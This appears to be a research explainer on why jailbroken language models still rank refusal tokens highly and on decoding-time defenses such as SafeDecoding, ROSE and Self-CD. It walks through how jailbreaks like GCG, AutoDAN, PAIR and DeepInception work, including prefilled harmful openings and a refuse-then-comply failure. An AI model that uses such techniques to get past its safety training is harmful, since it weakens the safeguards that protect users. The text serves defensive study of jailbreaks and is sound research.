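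The same experiments show how sensitive base models are to the exact form of an opening. Two versions of the cue "Okay" differed only in the spaces and line breaks around the word, but the model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one version and 0.2% with the other. With the safer version, the model tended to reason about the request before responding.

### Base models already refuse

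Base models also refuse some harmful requests, which suggests that refusals don't come only from safety training. A jailbreak that cancels the effect of that training might therefore still leave refusal tokens near the top. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. The base models used greedy decoding, and a response counted as a refusal if it opened with a common refusal phrase. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports refusal rates of 15% to 48% for base models on harmful queries.

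These rates make a high-ranking refusal after a jailbreak less surprising. If a refusal opening ranks first on about half of harmful requests before any safety training, it probably ranks close to first on many of the others. In a jailbroken chat model, too, a refusal may be only slightly less likely than the top candidate.

A base model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt, because the model has no fixed format for conversation. Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt simply labeled the speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also included Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Many of these were "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand or not to know how to help.

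Some of the support for refusals may come from the assistant role, which the chat format sets up around the user's text. If so, a role-play jailbreak that replaces the assistant with an unscrupulous character should push refusal tokens lower than an optimized string added to the end of the request. This is a guess, since the base-model tests included no jailbreaks.

The main doubt about these results is whether the models were base models in the usual sense. Qwen2's pre-training data included instruction-following examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and Qwen 1.5's data may have been similar. Google filtered Gemma 2's pre-training data to reduce unsafe text, which may have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can also contain its refusals.

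Some developers deliberately add refusals to pre-training data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues made from harmful web texts, in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. A model trained on such data would have learned from many refusals even if it had only ever been trained to predict text.

Copied ChatGPT output can't be the only source of refusals in base models. The web data for LLaMA 1 7B predates ChatGPT, and the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. The Pile is older still. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, whereas those of Vicuna, its chat version, came with long moral explanations. Copied ChatGPT output may explain why newer base models phrase their refusals so much like a chat model. Another likely source of refusals is ordinary online conversation, where people often write that they're sorry but can't help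 because they don't know the answer.

Experiments on the models' internal activations show a similar split between newer and older models. A "refusal direction" is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations of the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, and directions from either the base model or its chat version worked. Adding it also made LLaMA 1 refuse more often. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 but made little difference in LLaMA 1. Safety training therefore seems mostly to strengthen a mechanism that pre-training had already produced in the two newer models, though it may have added a partly different one in LLaMA 1.

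*SafeEvo* isolates "refusal circuits" in base models, each containing less than 1% of the model's parameters. When a circuit was removed, the rest of the network never refused, which is good evidence that refusals depend on a small part of the network. Every circuit also refused all the harmful queries in a held-out set. This is weaker evidence that the circuits detect harm, because a circuit that refused every request would get the same result.

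### An attack only needs first place

Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so attackers usually have no reason to push refusal tokens to the bottom of the ranking.

The mathematics of an optimized attack such as GCG shows why it may stop well short of that. If the target is simplified to a single token, the attack searches for a string that reduces the loss $L = -\log p_{\text{Sure}}$. For any other token $j$ with logit $u_j$ and probability $p_j$, the softmax formula gives

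$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = p_j$$

Lowering the logit of "Sorry" helps the attack in proportion to the current probability of "Sorry". Once that probability has fallen from, say, 0.95 to 0.05, a small reduction in the logit helps only a nineteenth as much as it did at the start.

The gap between the two logits must change by about 7.3 to get from that starting point to the invented distribution, in which "Sure" has a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" has 0.05. Lowering the probability of "Sorry" to one in a billion would take a total change of about 25, and the additional change would raise the probability of "Sure" by at most 0.05.

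People select hand-written jailbreaks in a similar way, though without a formula to minimize. They keep and share the prompts that work, judging by the visible answer, which doesn't show where the refusal tokens ranked.

The attacker's goal explains why refusal tokens can stay near the top, but the earlier results for AutoDAN on Vicuna and DIJA on diffusion models suggest that they don't always. An attacker who expected random sampling, or who expected a defense that promotes refusal tokens, would also have a reason to lower those tokens' probabilities.

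Winning first place at a few positions is usually enough because each new token tends to fit the text before it. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this tendency autoregressive consistency and give it an idealized definition. A base model has the property on a set of responses if, for any number $\epsilon$ above zero, there is a position $t_c$ after which

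$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the response. In words, once enough of the response is in place, the model is almost certain of each token that follows. The definition covers refusals and harmful answers alike, so the model tends to continue whichever one has begun.

Lyu and colleagues checked a weaker version of this on the base models Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then recorded the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in the response. For both kinds of response, the average rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off. They note that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, where many wordings would fit.

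Chat models show the same tendency in their behavior. When Qi and colleagues started a chat model's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens. A jailbreak that gets the model to write such an opening itself also makes a harmful completion more likely.

Consistency may also explain why safety training concentrates on the opening. When a model trains on an example refusal, the loss at each position is the negative log-probability of the correct token, so training pushes that token's logit up with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a response to a harmful request, so the push is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", it might give "request" a probability of 0.99, and the push is only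 0.01. Early tokens therefore receive most of the training signal, and the probabilities of later ones change little because the base model already predicted them.

Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for training on example refusals and for direct preference optimization, a common preference alignment method. If the base model has autoregressive consistency, and the learning rate and several gradients stay within fixed limits, the model's predictions at late positions remain close to their original values through any fixed number of training steps.

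The proof assumes that late tokens have probabilities close to 1, but the measured probabilities are lower. If the average probability is 0.5, the average push is also 0.5, about half of what a very unlikely token would receive. This still favors the early tokens, but the push on later tokens isn't close to zero. Part of Qi and colleagues' result also has a simpler explanation. They measured divergence on harmful answers, and ordinary safety training contains almost no refusals after a harmful opening, so it provides little training signal to change the model's predictions there.

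### Does newer safety training still concentrate on the opening?

Qi and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. Measurements from 2026 suggest that training a model to reason about safety before it answers can change its probabilities over a much longer stretch of text. Such training doesn't always protect the model once a harmful answer has begun.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second model graded both the chain of thought and the final answer, and part of the score depended on whether the reasoning explicitly assessed the request's safety. The KL divergence from the original reasoning model stayed high throughout the response on safety data but remained low on general tasks.

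Rewarding the reasoning lets training change the model's predictions well beyond the first few tokens, so the divergence should last longer. It is comparable with Qi and colleagues' result only if it was measured on harmful answers. On safe responses, a lasting divergence might just reflect the new style of reasoning, and it wouldn't show that the model can return to a refusal after it starts to comply.

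In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead build a defense on shallow alignment. Since a short stretch of text can determine the rest of the response, they train the model to put an explicit safety decision in that stretch. Their versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B first write an assessment of the user's intent, then a decision such as "REFUSE" or "COMPLY", and then the reply. They compared each trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. They report that the divergence between the two was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually faded after it.

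This measurement is hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues calculated the divergence on the original chat model's direct answers, which contain no assessment or decision, but took the position of the decision from other responses, which the models wrote in the new format. A peak at the thirtieth token of a direct answer, for example, isn't necessarily related to a decision at the thirtieth token of a different response.

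Their other experiments are more informative because they changed the decision and observed the effect. Forcing the decision "REFUSE" made even the untrained models safe in all 104 test conversations, much as a forced "I apologize, but I cannot" did for base models. Ma and colleagues then forced "REFUSE" and followed it with the opening tokens of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of these tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama model resisted short openings well but became gradually less safe as the openings grew longer. Training helped Qwen3 only slightly with short openings and not at all with longer ones. The trained models' safety was therefore still shallow after the decision, to different degrees.

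Training made "COMPLY" very unlikely on direct harmful requests. Ma and colleagues drew 1,248 responses from each model under a range of sampling settings, and the trained models almost never output "COMPLY". The untrained Llama model output it occasionally, and about two thirds of those responses were harmful. These requests had no jailbreak, so the result doesn't show how "REFUSE" and "COMPLY" would rank under an attack.

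A third measurement concerns compliant responses that persist after safety training. In *deliberative alignment*, a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers, and smaller models can learn this from a stronger model's examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares smaller models trained this way with their original versions. The average KL divergence between the two versions was lower on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that the unsafe responses come from the original model, whose tendencies the training did not fully replace. If so, unsafe tendencies can persist after safety training, much as refusal tokens can stay near the top after a jailbreak. However, the difference in divergence could also arise because safe responses contain explicit safety reasoning, which the original model seldom writes.

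## How does SafeDecoding turn a lower-ranked refusal into an actual one?

Under greedy decoding, a refusal token in second place has no effect on the answer. SafeDecoding can move such a token into first place. For the first two tokens of a response, it compares the original model's probabilities with those of an expert model, a copy further trained to refuse, and raises the probabilities of tokens that this training made more likely. The original model then generates the rest of the response alone.

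### Training the expert

The expert's training data come from the original model. Xu and colleagues put together 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. (The paper's main text mentions 32 queries in 16 categories, but its dataset appendix has 36 in 18.) They had the model answer each query twice, with random sampling to vary the wording, and kept only the answers that GPT-4 judged to be explicit refusals, which gives at most 72 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these refusals with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Two passes through the data take less than a minute.

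Training on public fine-tuning datasets often shifts a model's first-token probabilities a lot. The two models' lists of likely tokens might then overlap so little that SafeDecoding would pick ungrammatical or meaningless tokens. Training on the model's own refusals avoids this because it makes wording the model already uses more likely.

None of the 72 examples is a helpful answer to a harmless question. The expert could fit its training data perfectly by refusing everything, and it does refuse many harmless requests when it runs alone.

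### Building the candidate list

At each of the first two steps, both models compute a next-token distribution from the same text. SafeDecoding takes the $k$ likeliest tokens from each model and keeps the ones that appear in both lists. It uses the smallest $k$ that leaves at least $c$ tokens, with $c = 5$ by default. If $V_k$ is the original model's top-$k$ list and $V'_k$ is the expert's, the candidates are

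$$V_k \cap V'_k \quad \text{for the smallest } k \text{ such that } |V_k \cap V'_k| \ge c$$

In the invented distribution from earlier, "Sure" has a probability of 0.80, "I" 0.08, "Sorry" 0.05, "As" 0.03 and "Here" 0.02. Suppose the expert gives "Sure" 0.05, "I" 0.50, "Sorry" 0.35, "As" 0.05 and "Here" 0.01, and every other token is less likely than these five in both models. With $k = 1$, the original model's list contains only "Sure" and the expert's only "I", so they share no tokens. With $k = 2$, they share "I". With $k = 4$, they share four tokens, and with $k = 5$ they also share "Here".

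A token has to rank in the top $k$ of both models to become a candidate, however likely it is in one of them. Suppose a stronger jailbreak pushed "I", "Sorry" and "As" below rank 300 in the original model, while "Sure", "Here", "Certainly", "Of" and "To" stayed in the top 15 of both. The search would stop at $k = 15$ or earlier, with only compliant openings as candidates. SafeDecoding then couldn't produce a refusal that starts with "Sorry", even if the expert gave that token a probability of 0.9.

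The original model's ranking of refusal tokens matters here. The cutoff rank, $k$, varies with how far down the two lists you have to go to find five shared tokens, and the paper doesn't report typical values.

### Scoring the candidates

Each candidate $x$ then gets a new score,

$$s(x) = p(x) + \alpha \, [\, p'(x) - p(x) \,]$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability, $p'$ is the expert's, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the difference between them counts. The default is $\alpha = 3$. For "Sure", the score is 0.80 + 3 × (0.05 − 0.80) = −1.45. The last two columns of the table show two ways of turning the scores back into probabilities.

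| Token | Original | Expert | Score | Negatives set to zero | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 | 0 | 0.027 |
| "I" | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0.563 | 0.438 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.399 | 0.296 |
| "As" | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.038 | 0.125 |
| "Here" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.113 |

"Sure" drops from first place to last, and greedy decoding now picks "I". SafeDecoding raises the probability of tokens that the refusal training made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely, without using a list of refusal words.

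Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 moves the scores from the original model's probabilities to the expert's. In this example, "I" overtakes "Sure" once $\alpha$ passes about 0.62, and "Sorry" does so at about 0.71. More generally, if the expert ranks a candidate refusal token above every other candidate, greedy decoding already picks it at $\alpha = 1$.

Setting $\alpha$ above 1 helps when a jailbreak partly works on the expert too. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.03, while the expert gives "Sure" 0.50 and "Sorry" 0.40. Under greedy decoding, either model alone would start with "Sure". With $\alpha = 3$, the combined scores are −0.30 for "Sure" and 1.14 for "Sorry", so the response starts with a refusal.

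At the default setting, the formula simplifies to

$$s(x) = 3\,p'(x) - 2\,p(x)$$

and the original model's probability has a minus sign. If the original model had given "Sorry" 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the token's score would have been slightly higher, 1.05 instead of 0.95, as long as it still made the candidate list. So a refusal token gets no credit in the score for being likely in the jailbroken model. Its position there only helps it become a candidate.

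### What happens to the negative scores

A probability can't be negative, so −1.45 needs further treatment. Xu and colleagues say only that they normalize the scores to sum to 1. Dividing each score by the total doesn't work, because the five scores add up to 0.92 and "Sure" would get a "probability" of −1.58. The total can also be negative, if the expert gives the candidates less than two thirds of the combined probability that the original model gives them. Dividing by it would then reverse the order of the tokens and could put "Sure" back in first place.

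The main experiments use greedy decoding, which needs only the order of the scores, so the missing detail shouldn't affect their results much. It matters more with random sampling. One option is to set negative scores to zero before dividing, which rules out "Sure" completely. Another is softmax, which *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) mentions as an example when describing the method. In the table, softmax gives "Sure" a 2.7% chance.

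Softmax flattens the distribution here because these scores always lie between −2 and 3, while the logits it normally works on can differ by 10 or more. "Here" has a probability of at most 0.02 in either model, yet softmax gives it 0.113. On a harmless prompt where both models give one token a probability of 0.92 and four others 0.02 each, softmax would reduce the first token's probability to 0.38, so random sampling would usually pick one of the others.

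An earlier method, *DExperts* (2021), avoids negative probabilities by combining logits before it applies softmax. It adds the difference between an expert's logits and those of an "anti-expert", a model of the unwanted kind of text, to the base model's logits. If the original model also serves as the anti-expert, the new probability of each token is proportional to

$$\frac{p'(x)^{\alpha}}{p(x)^{\alpha - 1}}$$

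which is never negative. With the numbers above and $\alpha = 3$, "I" gets 0.53, "Sorry" gets 0.47 and "Sure" gets about 5 in a million. This version has its own weakness, since dividing by a tiny $p(x)$ can give a huge boost to a token that was very unlikely in the original model. *DExperts* therefore limits the candidates to the base model's top tokens.

### Why two tokens are usually enough

The second step often decides whether the response is a refusal, because "I" can still lead to "I can help". Suppose that after "I" the original model gives "can" 0.50, "'m" 0.20 and "cannot" 0.10, while the expert gives them 0.05, 0.30 and 0.60. If all three are candidates, "can" scores −0.85, "'m" scores 0.50 and "cannot" scores 1.60, so the response begins "I cannot".

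From the third token on, the original model continues without the expert. The jailbreak is still in the prompt, but a response tends to continue the way it began. Xu and colleagues therefore applied the method only to the first $m = 2$ tokens. Applying it at every step would also have made responses overly cautious and slowed generation.

### Results on five models

The experiments cover five open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna, Llama 2 Chat, Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin. Dolphin is an "uncensored" model, meaning its developer tuned it to comply with requests that other chat models refuse.

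The six attacks include GCG and AutoDAN. A third, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request until it works. DeepInception is a fixed template that asks for a story whose characters write their own stories, several layers deep, with the harmful request in the innermost story. SAP30 is a set of attack prompts generated semi-automatically. The last attack combines 77 jailbreak templates from the internet with harmful questions.

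For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, the researchers created attack prompts for each model from the same 50 harmful requests, so each response accounts for 2 percentage points of the success rate. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The table gives attack success rates in percent, without and with SafeDecoding.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | SAP30 | Templates |
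|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100 → 4 | 88 → 0 | 88 → 4 | 100 → 0 | 83 → 9 | 40 → 5 |
| Llama 2 | 32 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 18 → 4 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Guanaco | 98 → 18 | 98 → 10 | 72 → 6 | 100 → 2 | 80 → 16 | 59 → 4 |
| Falcon | 90 → 8 | 82 → 0 | 72 → 12 | 96 → 0 | 88 → 7 | 62 → 8 |
| Dolphin | 96 → 24 | 98 → 40 | 82 → 64 | 100 → 100 | 89 → 65 | 89 → 44 |

The drops are large for Vicuna, Guanaco and Falcon under every attack. Llama 2 had less room to improve because it already resisted most of the attacks. Falcon had little safety to restore, since without a defense it complied with 80% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard benchmark. SafeDecoding still reduced this to 18%.

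SafeDecoding also compares well with the six other defenses in the paper, though not on every attack. On Vicuna, a filter that blocks prompts with improbable text stopped all the GCG prompts, whose optimized strings look like nonsense, but it had no effect on the other five attacks. None of the six defenses got DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna below 88%. On Llama 2, adding an example refusal to the prompt cut the success rate of all six attacks to 0%, compared with 4% for SafeDecoding on PAIR. But it also made the model much less useful.

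MT-Bench measures usefulness by scoring answers out of 10 on ordinary tasks such as writing, math and coding. With the example refusal in the prompt, Llama 2's score fell from 6.38 to 3.96. With SafeDecoding it fell only to 6.07, and Vicuna's fell from 6.70 to 6.63. SafeDecoding also lowered both models' helpfulness scores by about 4 to 5% on 800 instructions from a second benchmark, Just-Eval. Both benchmarks contain mostly ordinary requests, so they don't show how the method treats harmless questions that look dangerous.

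The average time per token rose by 3% on Llama 2 and 7% on Vicuna. The increase is small because the expert runs for only two tokens. If it ran for the whole response, each token would need two passes through a 7-billion-parameter network instead of one.

### What the settings change

Xu and colleagues varied $\alpha$, $m$ and $c$ on Vicuna. Raising any of them lowered the attack success rate at first, but further increases made little difference. They report stable results for $\alpha$ of at least 3, $m$ of at least 2 and $c$ of at least 7.

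The result for $\alpha$ fits the earlier example, in which the expert itself still ranked "Sure" first. If the expert always ranked a refusal first and that token was always a candidate, greedy decoding would already pick it at $\alpha = 1$, and a higher $\alpha$ would not help. Some improvement between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 3$ would therefore suggest that jailbreaks often weaken the expert's refusals too.

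A larger $c$ lengthens the candidate list, which helps only if the longer list includes refusal tokens that a shorter one left out. Given the result for $c$, the refusal tokens on some prompts probably ranked too low in one of the two lists to be among the first five shared tokens. The default of $c = 5$ is also slightly below the range the researchers call stable.

The SafeDecoding paper also reports results for top-p sampling instead of greedy decoding. The attack success rate rose somewhat as $p$ increased, which the paper attributes to sampling of harmful tokens whose probability SafeDecoding had lowered. If the software set negative scores to zero, such a token could be sampled at the first two steps only if its probability in the expert was more than two thirds of its probability in the original model. If the software used softmax, any candidate could be sampled.

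### How much of the refusal comes from the expert?

SafeDecoding steers the jailbroken model with an expert model that has just been trained to refuse, and the expert may account for most of the method's success. That success therefore doesn't by itself show that a jailbroken model is close to refusing and needs only a small push. To check how much the expert contributes, Xu and colleagues tested Vicuna's expert alone and also used it as a classifier to detect jailbreaks. The attack columns show success rates.

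| Setup on Vicuna | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 88% | 88% | 100% | 6.70 |
| Expert alone | 8% | 8% | 18% | 0% | 3.46 |
| Expert as classifier | 30% | 70% | 8% | 98% | not given |
| SafeDecoding | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6.63 |

The expert alone gives most of the protection. SafeDecoding improves on it by two responses out of 50 on GCG and four on AutoDAN, which could be partly chance. The seven-response improvement on PAIR is more convincing. The subtraction in the formula could explain it, since it lets SafeDecoding refuse even when the expert alone would comply.

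The larger difference is in usefulness. The expert's MT-Bench score is about half the original model's, partly because it refuses harmless requests. SafeDecoding avoids nearly all of this loss. There are at least two possible reasons.

The candidate list can help protect harmless answers from the expert's excessive refusals. Suppose someone asks how to look after a wooden table, and the original model gives "To" a probability of 0.90 and "I" 0.01, while the expert gives "To" 0.50 and "I" 0.30. If both tokens are candidates, "To" scores −0.30 and "I" scores 0.88, so the response starts with "I" and may become a refusal. If the original model ranks "I" too low for it to be a candidate, the response can't start with "I". Even if "I" is chosen, the original model might rank "cannot" too low to be a candidate at the second step.

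The other possible reason is that the expert alone writes the whole response, whereas SafeDecoding uses it for only the first two tokens and the original model for all the others. The expert's later text may be worse even when it doesn't refuse. A fairer comparison would let the expert choose the first two tokens freely and have the original model write the rest. If the MT-Bench score stayed near 6.63, the candidate list would have little to do with keeping the model useful.

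The classifier results suggest that the expert's refusals don't depend on an ability to label harm when asked. The expert refused every DeepInception prompt, but the attack still succeeded 98% of the time when the expert was used as a classifier. On Llama 2, the expert often responded to the query instead of classifying it. Classification is a separate task, so these failures don't show what information the expert's first-token probabilities contain.

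The expert doesn't have to be a copy of the model it protects. Xu and colleagues trained a "universal" expert from Vicuna on refusals and other responses collected from several models, then applied it to Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. It worked about as well as each model's own expert. On Guanaco, GCG succeeded 20% of the time with the universal expert and 18% with Guanaco's own, while AutoDAN succeeded 6% and 10% of the time, respectively. One model's tendency to refuse can therefore steer another model if they share a vocabulary, since the formula compares the same tokens in both.

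Xu and colleagues similarly write in a 2025 poster that SafeDecoding identifies harmful queries from the shift in token probabilities between the original model and the expert. By this description, the original model doesn't need to have recognized the query as harmful.

Still, SafeDecoding's refusals are evidence about the original model, because SafeDecoding can only pick tokens from that model's top $k$. Whenever it produced a refusal, the opening tokens of that refusal must have been among those candidates. On Vicuna it refused nearly all the attack prompts, which is broader evidence for the original observation than one figure of one GCG prompt.

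It held even for AutoDAN, the attack that raised the probability of Vicuna's top token in Chen and colleagues' tests, because SafeDecoding only requires a refusal token to rank high enough. How high is unclear without the values of $k$, and a common word like "I" could rank near the top for reasons unrelated to refusing.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng call the same dependence a weakness because SafeDecoding discards safety-related tokens that the original model ranks too low. Their own method can switch to the union of the two models' top lists, so a refusal token can become a candidate even if only the expert ranks it highly.

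They also tested SafeDecoding's formula with a much weaker expert, using the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to guide the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The attack started each response with 20 tokens of a harmful answer, and they measured usefulness on math word problems. A small $\alpha$ didn't protect the model enough, and a larger one severely reduced its math performance. This was partly because the candidate list could exclude the large model's best tokens when the small model didn't rank them highly. The original SafeDecoding experiments avoid this problem by using experts the same size as the models they guide.

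### Where the defense fails

In 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight, the model first rejected the harmful request and then agreed to it, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. The method does not steer the response after the first two tokens, and the jailbreak is still in the prompt. The base models that Qi and colleagues tested also gave some harmful answers after a forced "I cannot".

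In the paper's example, a DeepInception prompt asks Guanaco for nested stories in which the characters plan a weapon for an assassination. Guanaco first apologizes that, as just an AI assistant, it is "not able to create a science fiction with more than 5 characters". It then continues with "However" and gives an overview of how the characters might discuss the weapon, layer by layer. SafeDecoding had made refusal wording more likely, but the model completed it with an excuse about the number of characters, which didn't mention danger and allowed the story to go on.

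Counting refusal phrases misses this kind of failure. Guanaco's attack success rate under DeepInception with SafeDecoding is only 2%, but its average harm score, which GPT-4 assigned on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, is 2.54. If every response with a refusal phrase had been harmless, the average could have been at most 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. Many of the apparent refusals must therefore have contained something GPT-4 considered harmful. SafeDecoding did lower the average harm score, from 4.34 to 2.54, but by proportionally much less than it lowered the attack success rate, which fell from 100% to 2%.

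The method was least effective on Dolphin. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and the average harm score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Dolphin's improvements on GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are uncertain because the paper marks the results with SafeDecoding as coming from attack prompts made for Llama 2, but doesn't mark the results without it. If the two sets of prompts differed, some of the improvement may have come from weaker attacks. Even without a jailbreak, Dolphin with SafeDecoding still complied with 66% of the requests from AdvBench.

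Dolphin's expert may not have learned to refuse well. Dolphin rarely refuses, so Xu and colleagues collected the expert's training examples by telling Dolphin in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, that it wants to reject users' requests. The expert then had to refuse without that instruction. Alternatively, the expert may have learned to refuse, but refusal tokens may have ranked too low in the original Dolphin to become candidates. Running Dolphin's expert alone would help distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues report that test only for Vicuna.

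## What other methods raise refusal tokens during generation?

SafeDecoding can only start a refusal with tokens that already rank in the original model's top $k$. Other defenses also raise refusal tokens, and some don't need those tokens to rank high. The crudest way is to add a fixed amount to the logits of a list of words, which PACT tested with its 50 safety tokens. Most published methods instead vary the increase with the prompt.

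If a defense only reorders the jailbroken model's top candidates, every refusal it produces shows that refusal wording was among them. A defense that takes the refusal from a second model or a fixed phrase can succeed even if the jailbroken model ranked "Sorry" 30,000th, so its success is little evidence about that model.

### Contrasting a normal prompt with a reversed one

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, get the push from the model itself. Their method, ROSE, runs the model twice on the same request. One run has a normal system prompt that asks for safe and helpful answers, and the other has a reversed prompt that asks for harmful and unhelpful ones. The new logit of each token $v$ is

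$$u(v) = u_{\text{normal}}(v) - \alpha \, u_{\text{reversed}}(v)$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ for written answers. After softmax, this makes each token's probability proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{normal}}(v)}{p_{\text{reversed}}(v)^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a jailbroken model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "Sorry" 0.05 under the normal prompt, as in the earlier invented distribution, and 0.95 and 0.001 under the reversed one. "Sure" then scores 0.80/√0.95, or about 0.82, and "Sorry" scores 0.05/√0.001, or about 1.58, so the response starts with a refusal. When "Sure" is 16 times as likely as "Sorry" under the normal prompt, "Sorry" scores higher only if "Sure" is more than 256 (16 squared) times as likely as "Sorry" under the reversed prompt.

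A refusal token that ranks close behind "Sure" needs a smaller boost to overtake it. But ROSE doesn't restrict its choice to a list of top candidates, so with enough contrast it can choose any token in the vocabulary. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 under the normal prompt would score higher than both words in this example if its probability under the reversed prompt were one in a billion. A refusal under ROSE therefore shows that the system prompt still affects the jailbroken model's probabilities, but it doesn't show that refusal tokens ranked high.

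In this formula, $\alpha$ also has to stay below 1. If both prompts gave the same probabilities, $\alpha = 0.5$ would preserve the token ranking, but a value above 1 would reverse it and put the least likely token first. In a test on Alpaca-7B, performance fell at $\alpha = 1.1$.

Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE on five families of chat models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. It raised safety scores by up to 14 percentage points over greedy decoding. On CValues, a classification test about safety and responsibility, the reversed prompt raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Accuracy also rose to 71.4% when the second run had no system prompt, and to 71.7% when its prompt was nonsense about a juggler. Most of the gain on this test therefore seems to come from strengthening the normal prompt's effect rather than from suppressing bad behavior.

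Nearly all of these tests used requests without a jailbreak. The exception was a test that put a common jailbreak prompt before each query to two safety-tuned Llama models. In that test, ChatGPT judged the ROSE responses better than ordinary ones.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested ROSE more broadly in *TERM*, using it as a comparison for their own defense under seven jailbreak attacks. ROSE raised the defense success rate, the share of harmful prompts judged to have produced a safe response, from 38% to 80% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 30% to 51% on Gemma 2 9B, but only from 41% to 45% on Qwen2.5 7B. The gains may differ because some models react more strongly to their system prompts than others. Zhong and colleagues found that ROSE helped most where the reversed prompt did the most damage when used alone.

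ROSE needs no training, but it processes every token of the response under both prompts, which roughly doubles the computation.

### Turning the same tokens down

A contrast between prompts can also make refusals less likely. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted to reduce over-refusal, such as when a model declines to explain how to kill a Python process. They found that models gave similar attention to a word like "kill" whether or not the surrounding sentence was safe, and that a system prompt stressing safety increased this attention.

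Their method, Self-Contrastive Decoding (Self-CD), measures how much the safety prompt changes each token's score, then subtracts a multiple of that change:

$$u(v) = u_{\text{safety}}(v) - \alpha \, [\, u_{\text{safety}}(v) - u_{\text{plain}}(v) \,]$$

Here $u_{\text{plain}}$ is the score without the safety prompt. The safety prompt raises the scores of words like "Sorry", so the subtraction lowers them. At $\alpha = 1$ the safety prompt cancels out, and the refusal rates Shi and colleagues measured match those without the prompt. They recommend $\alpha = 2.5$, which gives $2.5\,u_{\text{plain}} - 1.5\,u_{\text{safety}}$ and reduces refusals below their normal level.

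Across eight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the average refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions was 37.2% with the safety prompt, 20.5% without it and 4.8% with Self-CD. Removing the safety prompt accounts for about half of the drop from 37.2% to 4.8%.

Self-CD subtracts the same way for every request, harmful or not. Shi and colleagues found that answers to harmful questions stayed almost as safe. But in *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that Self-CD reduced refusals of plain harmful requests from above 99% to between 91.5% and 94.5% on three newer models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

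When Dang and colleagues tested Self-CD on Llama 3.1 8B, the defense success rate against jailbreaks rose from 38% to 55%, and over-refusal rose slightly. Self-CD is meant to suppress refusals, so both rates should have fallen. Their setup may therefore have differed from the original.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues' own method, adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), can raise or lower the probabilities of refusal tokens. It builds on the reverse of the SafeDecoding observation: when a model refuses, tokens that could start an answer can still be among its top candidates. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Qwen3-8B refused, starting with "I", which had a probability of 60.8%. "Kill" and "Sure", which could have started an answer, were also among the top five tokens, at 0.87% and 0.41%. Qi, Lyu and colleagues infer that the model can recognize the option of answering,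 but this inference is as weak as Xu and colleagues' inference about awareness of attacks.

To find the refusal tokens, AdaCD runs the model with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" and computes

$$\Delta P(v) = \text{softmax}\,[\, u_{\text{refuse}}(v) - u_{\text{plain}}(v) \,]$$

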